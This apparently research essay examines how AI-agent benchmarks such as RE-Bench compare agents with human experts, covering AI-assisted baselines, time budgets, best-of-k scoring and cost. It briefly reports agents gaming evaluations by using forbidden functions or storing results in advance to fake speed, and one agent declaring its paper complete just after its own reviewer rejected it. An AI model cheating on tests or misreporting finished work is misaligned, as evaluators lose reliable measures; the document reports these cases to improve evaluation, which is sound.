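Recalling information is the strongest candidate for being counted as part of the skill. Working engineers often look things up, and their employers pay for that time, so an agent that already knows how to set up port forwarding has a real advantage in that job. Recall may also take up about the same share of a long task as of a short one. If it took a quarter of the time on RE-Bench, each baseliner would have spent two of the eight hours on it, although METR's small review did not establish that it did.

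Fithian found that AI difficulty hardly rises with human time for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Overhead can explain this only if it varies between tasks. A constant overhead would have the opposite effect. If one task took 1 minute of actual work and another took 10, and each had 5 minutes of overhead, the recorded times would be 6 and 15 minutes. A tenfold difference in work would then look like a 2.5-fold difference in length, and AI difficulty would seem to rise steeply with human time. But if some easy tasks have long instructions and some hard ones have short instructions, the recorded times will be a poor guide to difficulty.

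### Experts who use AI

Kwa and colleagues suspect that access to AI tools raised the human scores on RE-Bench. If so, experts working without AI would have overtaken the agents later than METR's experts did, or perhaps not within the time allowed.

AI tools may not have helped the RE-Bench baseliners much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by about 20 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). That study used data from February to June 2025, so its tools were probably better than those the baseliners had in 2024.

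But the developers in that study were working on their own projects and had a lot of context that the AI lacked. RE-Bench baseliners were new to the code and perhaps sometimes to the technique, so AI could help them more. It probably raised their scores, by an unknown and possibly small amount.

Allowing experts to use AI also changes what the human baseline measures. In a hypothetical example, an agent working alone scores 0.7 on a task, which is above the experts' average of 0.6 without AI but below their average of 0.9 with it.

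- The agent beats the unaided expert by 0.1. This comparison is the relevant one for a claim that AI has reached or passed human ability.
- The expert with AI beats the agent by 0.2. A company that already has the agent would therefore still gain from paying a person to work with it.
- AI raises the expert's own score by 0.3. Researchers call such a gain uplift, and it matters most for estimates of how much AI is already speeding up research.

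All three results can be true at once, so "the agent outperformed human experts" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says which experts. RE-Bench comes closest to the second comparison, because its experts could use AI and the agents worked alone. But an expert who is allowed to use AI may use it constantly or hardly at all, so the human average probably combines scores from people who relied on it and people who worked almost unaided.

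The standard set by experts using AI also rises as the tools improve. In METR's pilot study with the fine-tuning script, people using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result about 1.8 times as fast. A human baseline collected with Opus 4.6 would therefore understate what people can do with Fable 5, even on the same task and with the same kind of participant.

The speed-up of 1.8 applies to one task and one performance target. It could be quite different at a lower or higher target if the early improvements to the script are easy with either model and the later ones are hard. The pilot also has no unaided group, so it cannot show how much either model adds to what people can do alone.

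As tools improve, a baseliner will be able to give the whole task to an agent and submit its output. The "human" score would then largely measure that agent's performance, and we would learn little about human ability by comparing it with another agent's score.

### Recruiting people to work without AI

Evaluators could avoid this by forbidding AI, but fewer people are now willing to work without it. METR began a second productivity study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had joined the first. Each developer described a task from their own project, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

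When METR surveyed the developers, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR also found it harder to recruit and keep developers, which it attributes mainly to their higher expectations of AI, although a pay cut probably contributed.

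The missing tasks are those where AI would have helped most, so the study probably underestimates its benefit. Developers from the first study now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Becker and colleagues believe the true speed-up is larger than it was in early 2025 but regard these data as very weak evidence for its size.

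A benchmark such as RE-Bench would avoid part of this problem because the evaluators choose the tasks, and METR lists fixed tasks among its possible remedies. But people can still decline to take part, and an unaided baseline would then come from those who mind working without AI the least. They might be unusually skilled programmers who have never needed it or people who have fallen behind current practice, so the baseline could be too high or too low. Even willing participants may be out of practice at working without AI. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

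Study participants also differ in how well they use AI, according to 16 specialists whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. The specialists, who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance, also reported that control groups could easily get access to AI and that models sometimes changed during a study. One distinguished between how well people use AI for a task today and how well they would use it after several years of practice. RE-Bench's human scores can measure only the first, and only for the tools and habits of 2024.

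Evaluators can control some of this. The remedies Paskov and colleagues collected include training participants to a similar level of skill with AI and using one fixed version of the model throughout the study. The training would familiarize participants with the AI tools, as a practice task does with the test platform, and a fixed version would at least let later readers know which AI the experts had.

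## How the time budget shapes the result

On RE-Bench, the agents scored higher with two hours, and the experts scored higher with 32 hours. Evaluators present results like this as curves of average score against time budget. The crossover is the point where the human curve rises above the agent curve.

Many of these curves use the best score so far. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), for example, takes each run's best score up to a given moment and averages them across runs. A participant who breaks a working solution keeps the credit for the earlier version, so a single run's curve never falls. *MLE-bench* (2024) instead scores the solution the agent would submit at each moment. Its GPT-4o agent had 100 hours for each machine-learning competition, and its medal count sometimes went down because the agent was not good at choosing its best attempt.

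Evaluators can obtain the points on a curve by recording scores several times during one long run, or by doing a separate run for each time budget. The two methods can give different results. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes for data-science tasks, treats producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step as different capabilities. A participant with 20 minutes may spend the first four preparing for later improvements, so their score at that point may understate what they could have achieved with only four minutes.

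### Three meanings of equal time

Clock time is all the time from the start to the end of an attempt, including meals and sleep. Active working time is only the time the participant spends working on the task. Total time over parallel attempts is the sum of the hours spent on each attempt, even if the attempts overlap or different people make them.

At long budgets, hours worked and hours elapsed differ greatly. An expert who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Thursday, puts in 32 hours of work over 80 elapsed hours. An agent that starts at the same time and runs without stopping reaches 32 hours at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. If it makes 16 two-hour attempts in parallel, it uses its 32 hours by 11 a.m. on Monday.

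RE-Bench compares people and agents by total working time across attempts. In The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR researcher Neev Parikh said that time was the simplest thing to hold constant, although METR would also like to compare costs. Baseliners usually worked their eight hours in one stretch, but some spread them out. Those who came back the next morning were rested and might have had a new idea overnight, without the break counting toward their recorded time, whereas an agent gains nothing from a pause.

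Machine-learning work also involves a lot of waiting. According to *Timely Machine* (2026), running tools, mainly to train models, takes up most of the time. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which participants replicate published AI research from scratch, had people record their hours on a timesheet, including the hours when experiments ran unattended. An eight-hour training run therefore used up eight hours of a person's budget even if they slept through it. This is fair because training time also counts against an agent's budget.

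Waiting for experiments limits how much agents gain from writing code quickly. Suppose an expert spends four hours reading, thinking and programming, and another four waiting. An agent that does the first part ten times as fast still has to wait four hours, so it finishes in 4 hours 24 minutes and is only 1.8 times as fast overall. On a task with very short experiments, its advantage would be close to tenfold.

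Participants can use some of the waiting time. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, two Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish at the longer limits. Two GPT models ran more commands in the background and kept working. Human experts can likewise read a paper while a model trains.

An agent's speed also depends on the company that runs the model. METR tested DeepSeek-R1 through an outside provider and found that it was slow to generate its reasoning. METR doubted that this delay explained R1's poor RE-Bench results, because R1 split its time between reasoning and running commands much as other models did.

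### Where the two-hour human scores come from

METR took the two-hour human scores from partway through eight-hour attempts. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) both explain that METR asked baseliners to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score by eight hours, and recorded their scores at both points. Parikh confirmed that all the human attempts lasted eight hours and that METR treated the first two hours as a two-hour attempt. In total, 61 experts made 71 attempts.

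An announced deadline is one that participants know about and plan for. At an intermediate deadline, evaluators record the score while work continues. The two-hour mark on RE-Bench had features of both, since the human experts knew about it but still had six hours left.

People who plan for eight hours may score low after two, because their early work may only raise the score later. They can sensibly spend the first two hours reading the code, looking up earlier research and building tools to measure their experiments. They may also have started a rewrite that does not work until it is complete, or a training run that has not finished.

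According to Parikh, RE-Bench baseliners made little progress in the first two hours because they spent most of that time getting familiar with the task, whereas agents wrote a first solution within about three minutes and made some progress within 15 minutes. METR did not record the baseliners' sessions, so there is no detailed breakdown of how they spent those two hours.

Experts with a strict two-hour limit might have done better. METR designed the tasks so that the first improvements are fairly easy to find, and somebody in a hurry would look for those first. METR cautions that asking for good scores both at two hours and later may have lowered both scores. If so, the results overstate the agents' early lead and understate the experts' later one.

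At the two-hour mark, METR compared finished attempts by agents with unfinished work by people. For the two DeepSeek models, it made four separate half-hour runs and kept the best result.

Experiments with agents indicate that an announced time limit can substantially affect their scores. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours and changed nothing else. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. When Opus was told it had four hours, it often stopped work on the aircraft after about one.

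*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared runs of an agent called Malena that differed only in the stated time limit and the reminders of time left. After the same number of hours, the agent's scores varied considerably with the limit, probably because it explored more when the limit was longer. Other models are less affected by the limit. GLM-5.3 worked equally long on the aircraft task, and scored the same, whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

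Human experts probably adjust their work to the deadline at least somewhat, but METR had no group with a two-hour limit, so the size of this effect on RE-Bench is unknown.

### How setup time creates an early lead

A simple model helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose a person and an agent both gain 0.1 per productive hour, but the person first needs an hour to read the instructions and understand the code. In general, if both gain *r* per hour and the person needs *s* hours of setup, then after *t* hours (with *t* longer than *s*):

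human score = *r* × (*t* − *s*)

agent score = *r* × *t*

The agent's lead is *r* × *s*, which is 0.1 with the numbers above, whatever the value of *t*. The ratio of the agent's score to the human's is *t* / (*t* − *s*), which falls as *t* grows. The agent has twice the human score at two hours (0.2 against 0.1) but only 1.14 times at eight (0.8 against 0.7). Because the lead stays constant, setup time alone cannot produce a crossover.

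Setup time could, however, account for all of the agents' early lead on RE-Bench. If *s* is 1.5 hours, the model gives their fourfold lead at two hours without any advantage in skill, and Parikh said that people typically spend the first hour or two on research. This shows only that setup time would be enough to explain the lead, not that it was the sole cause, because the agents also benefited from having several attempts.

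The model predicts that, with the same 1.5 hours of setup, agents would still be about 5 per cent ahead at 32 hours. The experts actually scored twice as high as the agents, which the model does not explain.

### Why people overtake

To overtake the agent, people must at some point improve faster than it does. The simplest case is an agent that stops improving, like the one in the last column of the table, which reaches 0.5 after five hours and stays there.

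| Hours | Human, with one hour of setup | Agent that keeps improving | Agent that stops at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The person matches this agent's score at six hours and leads by 0.2 at eight. If the agent's score plateaus at *P*, the person catches up at *s* + *P* / *r* hours. An extra hour of setup or a plateau 0.1 higher would therefore each delay this by an hour.

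Without the setup hour, the person and the agent would be level for the first five hours, and then the person would pull ahead. Without the plateau, the agent would lead throughout. The early lead and the late reversal therefore need separate explanations and separate evidence.

A person can overtake an agent that is still improving. In RE-Bench, agents' scores rise by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so the second hour adds about as much as the next two hours together, or the four after that. If an agent scores 0.2 at two hours and gains 0.1 with each doubling, it scores 0.3 at four hours and 0.4 at eight. The person in the table would match its score at four hours and lead by 0.3 at eight.

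Several results confirm that early agents' progress slowed over time. The GPT-4o agent in *MLE-bench* won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours and added others slowly over the rest of its 100-hour run. On PaperBench, the score of OpenAI's o1 hardly rose after the first hour, even though the researchers had removed its ability to stop early. Parikh said that agents tended to get stuck repeating their first approach, and that the main problem was poor long-range planning rather than a limited context window.

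Newer agents make better use of long time budgets. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing training data for other models, extended Kimi K3's limit from 45 minutes to three hours, and the model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. All six models that Cole and colleagues tested at several limits scored higher with more time, but with diminishing returns. On two tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by only 2 in the last quarter.

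If an agent plateaus above anything people reach in eight hours, no crossover will appear in that time. Recent agents are close to this on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page compiled from METR's published data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with an overall success rate of 97 per cent against the human eight-hour average.

A crossover can also occur between two AI models. Cole and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full one. Fable drew level at a quarter of the full limit and led by 10 points at the full limit. Astra used all the time it was given. Fable stopped after 82 to 88 per cent of it, but gained more from each doubling at the longer limits. Neither model needs an hour to get familiar with the task, so a reversal like the one in RE-Bench need not depend on anything specific to humans.

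### Testing the explanations

Changes to the experiment would affect the scores differently depending on which explanation is right. More than one may be right at once.

| Explanation | People have two hours and know it | People practise in the environment first | People work beyond eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need setup time | The two-hour score changes little, because they still have to understand the task | The two-hour score rises and the agent's early lead shrinks | The agent's lead goes on shrinking in proportion but never reverses |
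| People plan for eight hours | The two-hour score rises | Little changes | If they know of the longer limit, they may score lower at eight hours and higher at the end |
| Agents slow down sooner than people | The late reversal is unaffected | The crossover comes somewhat earlier and people still win at long budgets | The human lead grows until people slow down too |

In the example with the plateau, if practice removed the whole setup hour, the person would match the agent at two hours and the crossover would move from six hours to five. Real practice would save less than the full hour, because people would still have to understand the new problem.

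An experiment on agents provides some indirect evidence about the effect of practice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without experience from earlier, related tasks, at budgets of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The experienced agent's lead in final score shrank as the budget grew, apparently because the other agent caught up through its own experiments. The setup model predicts a constant gap in points, but it assumes that every hour adds the same amount. If later hours add less, a head start is worth fewer points as the budget grows. The experiment had only three repetitions at each budget, so the trend is tentative.

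### Extending the human curve past eight hours

METR had to estimate human scores beyond eight hours. For 16 hours, it took the better of two different experts' eight-hour results, and for 32 hours the best of four. METR acknowledges that this may not represent what people could do with more time. The estimate could be too low because one person working for longer can build on earlier work, or too high because the best of several experts is probably better than the average expert.

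Fatigue also makes it harder to extrapolate human performance beyond the time budget. A person probably works more slowly in the eighth hour of a demanding task than in the third. If evaluators extend the human curve at the pace of the last hour, they may underestimate what the same person would do after a night's sleep. If they use the average pace of the whole day, they assume that the person never tires and never runs out of easy improvements.

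Even without fatigue, two recorded scores don't determine the shape of a curve. The person in the example, who scores 0.1 at two hours and 0.7 at eight, could have been working on RE-Bench's fine-tuning script.

| Assumption about progress after eight hours | Score at 32 hours | Runtime of the script |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain every hour | 3.1 | 8 seconds |
| The same gain with every doubling of time | 1.3 | 66 seconds |
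| No further gain | 0.7 | 133 seconds |

All three assumptions fit the two observed scores perfectly. The first is hard to believe, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro only got the script down to 47 seconds. The reference solutions give a rough idea of what longer human work achieves. Parikh said the people who wrote the tasks spent a few days or perhaps a week on them, and their results define a score of 1. The baseliners averaged 0.64 after eight hours, so more time probably helps people a good deal, but the task writers also knew their tasks unusually well.

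PaperBench measured human performance beyond eight hours. It recruited eight people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs, who worked part-time for up to four weeks, and compared their progress on four papers with a 36-hour run of o1. The human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were digesting the paper. o1 led during this early period, but people were ahead after 24 hours.

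This is the same pattern as on RE-Bench, but here people actually kept working on one problem. However, three people attempted each paper, and only the best continued after the first week. The later part of the human curve therefore represents the strongest participants, while the o1 curve averages repeated runs, so a typical participant would have overtaken o1 later, if at all.

Extrapolation works reasonably well for agents because evaluators can run them many times for long periods. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) predicted agents' scores at 12 hours from their scores at two and four, with a median error of about 11 per cent. Two differently shaped curves predicted the scores almost equally well. The method used results from other tasks of the same type to estimate how scores usually change over time. The RE-Bench experts did not do longer runs from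 which this could be learned.

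## Counting the best of several attempts

The agents' scores on RE-Bench are best-of-k scores, as are METR's human scores for 16 and 32 hours. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) define best-of-k in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* as the expected score of the best of k independent attempts.

Under this rule, an agent can use a 32-hour budget for one attempt of 32 hours, four of eight hours, 16 of two hours or 64 of half an hour. METR tested DeepSeek-R1 with half-hour attempts, so even the agent's 16-hour score comes from attempts of no more than 30 minutes. METR chose this length after a little experimentation and used other lengths for other models, such as two hours for OpenAI's o1 at budgets of two hours or more. METR adapted the length of an attempt to the agents but not to the human baseliners, who always had eight hours.

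### Estimating best-of-k

Evaluators can estimate the best score from *k* attempts more reliably by running a larger number, *n*, and averaging the highest score over every possible group of *k*. If they ran only *k* attempts, such as four, and recorded the highest score, the result would depend heavily on luck.

Let *x*(1) be the lowest score and *x*(*n*) the highest. The score *x*(*i*) is the best in its group if the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 scores below it. This happens in C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) groups, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*n*, *k*) groups altogether, so the estimate is

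best-of-k = sum over *i* from *k* to *n* of *x*(*i*) × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimate is correct on average if the attempts are independent.

Suppose an agent scores 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 1.0 in five attempts. The estimated score for a single attempt is the average, 0.28. The estimate for the best of two attempts is the average of the higher scores in the ten possible pairs. The higher score is 1.0 in four pairs, 0.4 in three and 0 in three, so the estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52. For the best of four, there are five possible groups of four. Four of these include the 1.0, and the highest score in the fifth is 0.4, so the estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.88.

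The formula works only if *n* is at least *k*. METR ran DeepSeek-R1 at least seven times on each task. Seven half-hour runs are enough for a budget of three and a half hours, but a 16-hour score requires 32 runs. Evaluators with too few runs can draw from them at random and allow repeats, but the estimates are then too low on average. In the example, this method gives 0.70 for the best of four instead of 0.88.

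### Variable performers gain most

Now suppose that an expert is much steadier than this agent and would score 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 in five independent attempts.

| | One attempt | Best of two | Best of three | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable agent | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Steady expert | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The expert is well ahead on a single attempt and slightly ahead on the best of two, but the agent leads on the best of three or more. The order changes only because the agent's scores vary more, since neither the agent nor the expert learns or tires between attempts.

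Agents' scores vary a lot from one attempt to the next. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, with three attempts per paper. All seven models scored significantly higher on their best attempt than on average, which suggests that they are capable of many of the tasks but unreliable. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning raises the average score but can make rare excellent attempts even rarer. A new model could therefore beat its predecessor on single attempts but lose to it when only the best of many attempts counts.

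Benchmark designers disagree about whether to emphasise the average or the best score. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, ran each agent five times on seven machine-learning tasks. They wanted to measure typical performance, so they made the average their main result and put the best scores in an appendix. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports both figures for three runs of its main agent, then gives the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 to spend on the language model. This combines selection with extra working time, as PaperBench did with its human participants.

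### When the rule is fair

Best-of-k is a fair measure if an agent's user could, in practice, run several copies and tell which result is best. For example, a company that wants a faster fine-tuning script can start 16 agents, time their scripts and keep the fastest.

Most RE-Bench tasks are of this kind. Becker and a co-author point out on joelbkr that a simple scaffold could run the attempts one after another and submit the best, because agents can see their scores. Evaluators who select the best attempt are therefore doing only what an agent could do itself. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likewise describes the strategy as practical where answers are easy to check.

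The Scaling Law Experiment does not meet this condition because its score is hidden. METR left the task out of its DeepSeek-R1 evaluation because models often did well on it through lucky guesses, and best-of-k would have given them an unfair advantage. If each guess has a 10 per cent chance of being good enough, 16 attempts will include at least one good guess 81 per cent of the time. But a user who cannot tell which guesses are good and picks one at random still has only a 10 per cent chance of getting a good one.

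Some tasks fall between these extremes because the agent has an imperfect measure of its own success. In MLE-bench's machine-learning competitions, agents can test their solutions on the data they have, but they are scored on a hidden test set. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compares the solution an agent would choose itself with the one that scores best on the hidden test. With independent restarts over 24 hours, the agent's own choice was 6.8 percentile points worse, the largest gap of any search method in the study. With one continuous session, the gap was only 1.9 points, perhaps because the agent kept testing its solutions in the same way. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing solutions by their hidden test scores raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

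*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) calculates how much an imperfect judge reduces the benefit of extra attempts. Its model assumes that true quality and the judge's scores are both normally distributed. A judge that picks the better of two solutions 61.5 per cent of the time, roughly the accuracy of a good general-purpose language model on machine-learning programs, gets about 35 per cent of the gain that a perfect judge would. A judge that is right 79.4 per cent of the time gets 80 per cent of the gain. The weaker judge would need 907 candidates to do as well as the stronger judge does with eight.

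### High scores that are wrong

Choosing the best score also favours attempts whose scores are too good by chance. Suppose an agent writes 16 scripts that all really take 94 seconds, but differences between machines make the timings vary with a standard deviation of two seconds. The fastest timing will be about 90.5 seconds on average. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score for the winner is enough to correct this kind of bias. Here, evaluators would time the winning script again and report only the new result.

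Timing a script again does not help if the agent broke the rules, because the script will probably do well the second time too. METR has seen models use functions that a task forbids, or store results in advance so that their code appears to run faster. If 5 per cent of attempts get a high score by breaking the rules, the chance of including at least one of them is 19 per cent with four attempts, 56 per cent with 16 and 96 per cent with 64. That attempt may well be the one selected as the best, since cheating can produce scores that are impossible within the rules.

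METR reviewed some of DeepSeek-R1's runs by hand and found no cheating. Under best-of-k, such a review should focus on the winning attempts. If a winner is invalid, the reviewers have to check the runner-up, and so on until they find a valid solution.

Agents can also overfit without breaking any rule. *AIRA_2* attributes part of the gap between the solution an agent chooses and the best one it found to using the same validation data to improve solutions and to choose among them. The longer the search, the more likely the chosen solution fits quirks of that data.

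### Diminishing returns to restarts

Best-of-k can make agents look better than they are, but it can also make them look weak at long time budgets, because each attempt starts from scratch. On its sixteenth attempt, an agent may repeat mistakes it has already made 15 times.

For normally distributed scores, the mathematics is clear. Let *e*ₖ be the average amount by which the best of *k* attempts exceeds the average attempt, measured in standard deviations. Lee and colleagues prove that *e*ₖ is at most √(2 ln *k*). Write *z* for a single score in standard deviations from the mean. For any positive *t*, exp(*t* × *e*ₖ) is at most the expected value of the largest exp(*t* × *z*) among the *k* attempts. This in turn is at most the sum over all *k* attempts, *k* × exp(*t*²/2). Taking logarithms gives

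*e*ₖ ≤ (ln *k*) / *t* + *t* / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *k*), where it equals √(2 ln *k*). This minimum grows slowly with *k*. Increasing the number of attempts 128-fold, from 8 to 1,024, multiplies the gain by only 2.3.

If an agent's half-hour attempts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its best attempt would score about 0.41 with two hours, 0.55 with eight and 0.67 with 32. The agent would need more than 20 hours to match the 0.64 that the human experts averaged after eight.

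On RE-Bench, the agents' scores rise steadily with each doubling of the budget, which is somewhat faster than this, so exceptionally good attempts must be more common than a normal distribution implies. The forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains that many distributions allow at most logarithmic growth, and that only those with very frequent extreme scores can exceed it. Even logarithmic growth cannot make up for a large difference in ability. With 16 hours per task, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on RE-Bench as o1 did with one hour.

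The post also suggests that working on one solution for longer may exceed this limit, because an agent can refine what it already has. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* provides some evidence for this. With the model GLM 5.2, independent restarts did well at first but then slowed down. A method that used earlier results to decide what to try next finished 2.7 percentile points higher, although the confidence interval (−1.4 to 6.6) includes zero. One continuous session won medals significantly more often than any method that divided the 24 hours into separate attempts.

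Other recent results also suggest that models do better with more time or by combining attempts. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 76 per cent of MLE-bench's 75 competitions when given 48 hours, more than with its shorter time budget, though each budget was tested in only one run. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) cites a test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in which leading models of the time scored only 31.6 to 38.1 per cent, even with the best of 32 answers chosen. It argues that different attempts contain different parts of a solution, so a model has to combine them to show its full ability.

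Combining attempts can also lower the medal rate. In the GLM 5.2 study, three parallel sessions that could not communicate won medals in 52 per cent of competitions on a smaller set of tasks, against 56 per cent for one session. When the three could message each other, the figure fell to 33 per cent.

Restarting was probably the better strategy for the agents of 2024 and early 2025. Their scores within a single attempt levelled off early, and METR thought DeepSeek-R1 might have done better by starting again instead of trying to repair its own faulty code. Best-of-k therefore probably did not disadvantage the agents in the original RE-Bench comparison. It is more likely to understate what recent agents can do with 32 hours.

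### Best-of-k for people

If agents have several attempts and people have one, the comparison favours the agents. In the earlier example, the agent's best of four scores 0.88, which is 0.38 above the expert's single attempt (0.50) but only 0.29 above the expert's best of four (0.59).

A person cannot make a second independent attempt at a task because they remember the first. Evaluators have to use different people instead, so the best result from four experts reflects differences in ability as well as luck. It is a practical measure of what an employer would get by giving the same task to four contractors and keeping the best result.

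On RE-Bench, the number of human attempts depends on the time budget. The table compares that number with the number of half-hour attempts by an agent, and shows how much each side would gain from counting only its best attempt if its scores were normally distributed.

| Time budget | Agent attempts | Agent's gain, in standard deviations | Human attempts | Human gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
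| 2 hours | 4 | 1.03 | 1 (unfinished) | 0 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 1.77 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 32 | 2.07 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 2.34 | 4 | 1.03 |

At two hours, only the agent benefits from selection, which adds to its early lead. Between 8 and 32 hours, selection raises the human score by 1.03 standard deviations and the agent's by only 0.58, because the agent has already received the largest gains. If both sides' scores vary equally, the scoring rule alone makes people appear to improve faster over this period. With two-hour attempts, the agent would gain 0.74, still less than the human gain.

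Best-of-k therefore contributes to the crossover at both short and long budgets. But it cannot explain why people lead at 32 hours, because agents benefit more from selection at every budget in the table. If evaluators compared average single attempts instead, the human lead at long budgets would probably be larger. People and agents probably have different standard deviations, which METR's reports do not give.

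PaperBench instead favors the humans, because it compares the best of three people with an agent's average. Using the best of three agent runs would be fairer.

### Comparing cost instead of hours

Equal hours do not mean equal cost, and researchers were concerned about the cost of repeated attempts before RE-Bench. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested three elaborate coding agents against very simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One simple agent asked the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests. Another did the same but made the model's answers gradually more random. This second agent was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much as it did.

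Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone cannot show whether an agent's design is better, because developers can raise accuracy just by letting the agent retry. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero to over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. Evaluators should therefore control for cost even if they only want to know which design works best.

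Becker and the co-author also want evaluators to consider cost, but they expect this to make agents look better. They argue that agents in benchmarks often stop too early, before their performance levels off or before they have cost as much as a person would. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a person would probably need a few hours per task, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents cost a few dollars at most. On PaperBench, people had four times as long as the agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that people scored 41 per cent on the shared papers and the best agent scored 27 per cent.

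The PaperBench example is weaker than it looks because o1 plateaued early. Becker and the co-author accept that the shorter limit was reasonable in 2025, but they expect models from April 2026 to make better use of a longer one.

Agents also often stop before they have to. On PostTrainBench, which gives them ten hours to improve a language model, some models typically finished after two to four hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents spent less than half of their language model budget. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected it. A larger budget would not have helped these agents unless something made them use it, such as separate attempts or a prompt to keep working.

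Eight hours of a contractor's time at $80 an hour cost $640 before bonuses. In the GLM 5.2 study, a continuous 24-hour session cost about $12 for the model and between $24 and $85 for the hardware. If the contractor's hardware is charged at the same rates, a cost-matched comparison could allow roughly 7 to 18 such sessions for each human working day. The ratio varies widely between models. A single 12-hour attempt by o1 on *PaperBench* cost about $400, so the same money would not have paid for two.

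A cost limit would restrict how many attempts evaluators could allow, so a cheap agent could make many and an expensive one only a few. The limit would also have to cover failed attempts and the cost of checking the results. On PaperBench, automatic grading alone added about $66 per attempt.

Comparisons by cost go out of date when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for people choosing an agent, but not for researchers measuring progress in the models themselves, because an old result would look different whenever prices fell. An RE-Bench comparison by cost would therefore need a date, and evaluators would have to recalculate it regularly.

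More spending will help on some tasks more than others. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares language models with human experts by cost, finds that common techniques that use more computation on each answer rarely bring meaningful savings. Becker and a co-author expect extra labour to help most on large projects that agents can divide into parts, and on machine-learning experiments where trying many cheap options is worthwhile. Several RE-Bench tasks fit the second description well, so agents probably gain more from extra attempts there than they would in research without a usable score.

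## Using published research as the human standard

Paying people for long attempts is expensive, and many evaluators in 2026 used no baseliners. Instead, they tested whether an agent could beat a solution that researchers had already written, often the code behind a published paper. A single 12-hour human attempt at each of 100 problems would take 1,200 hours and cost $96,000 at $80 an hour, and the evaluators would need specialists from every field involved. Running existing code costs much less. Evaluators can also run it again on new data, and they don't have to worry that a baseliner gave up early or had trouble with the test platform.

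### What a published solution measures

Researchers describe their methods in papers but rarely report the hours they spent. A published solution may have taken one person two weeks or a team two years. On a graph of score against time, the human result is therefore a horizontal line instead of a curve. Evaluators can record when an agent reaches that line, but an agent that reaches it in two hours would not necessarily beat an expert given the same amount of time.

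Published research doesn't mark the limit of human ability, because researchers can stop once a result is good enough to publish. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *FrontierCS 2* that agents still score below the top human experts in heuristic programming contests, where people compete directly for the highest score.

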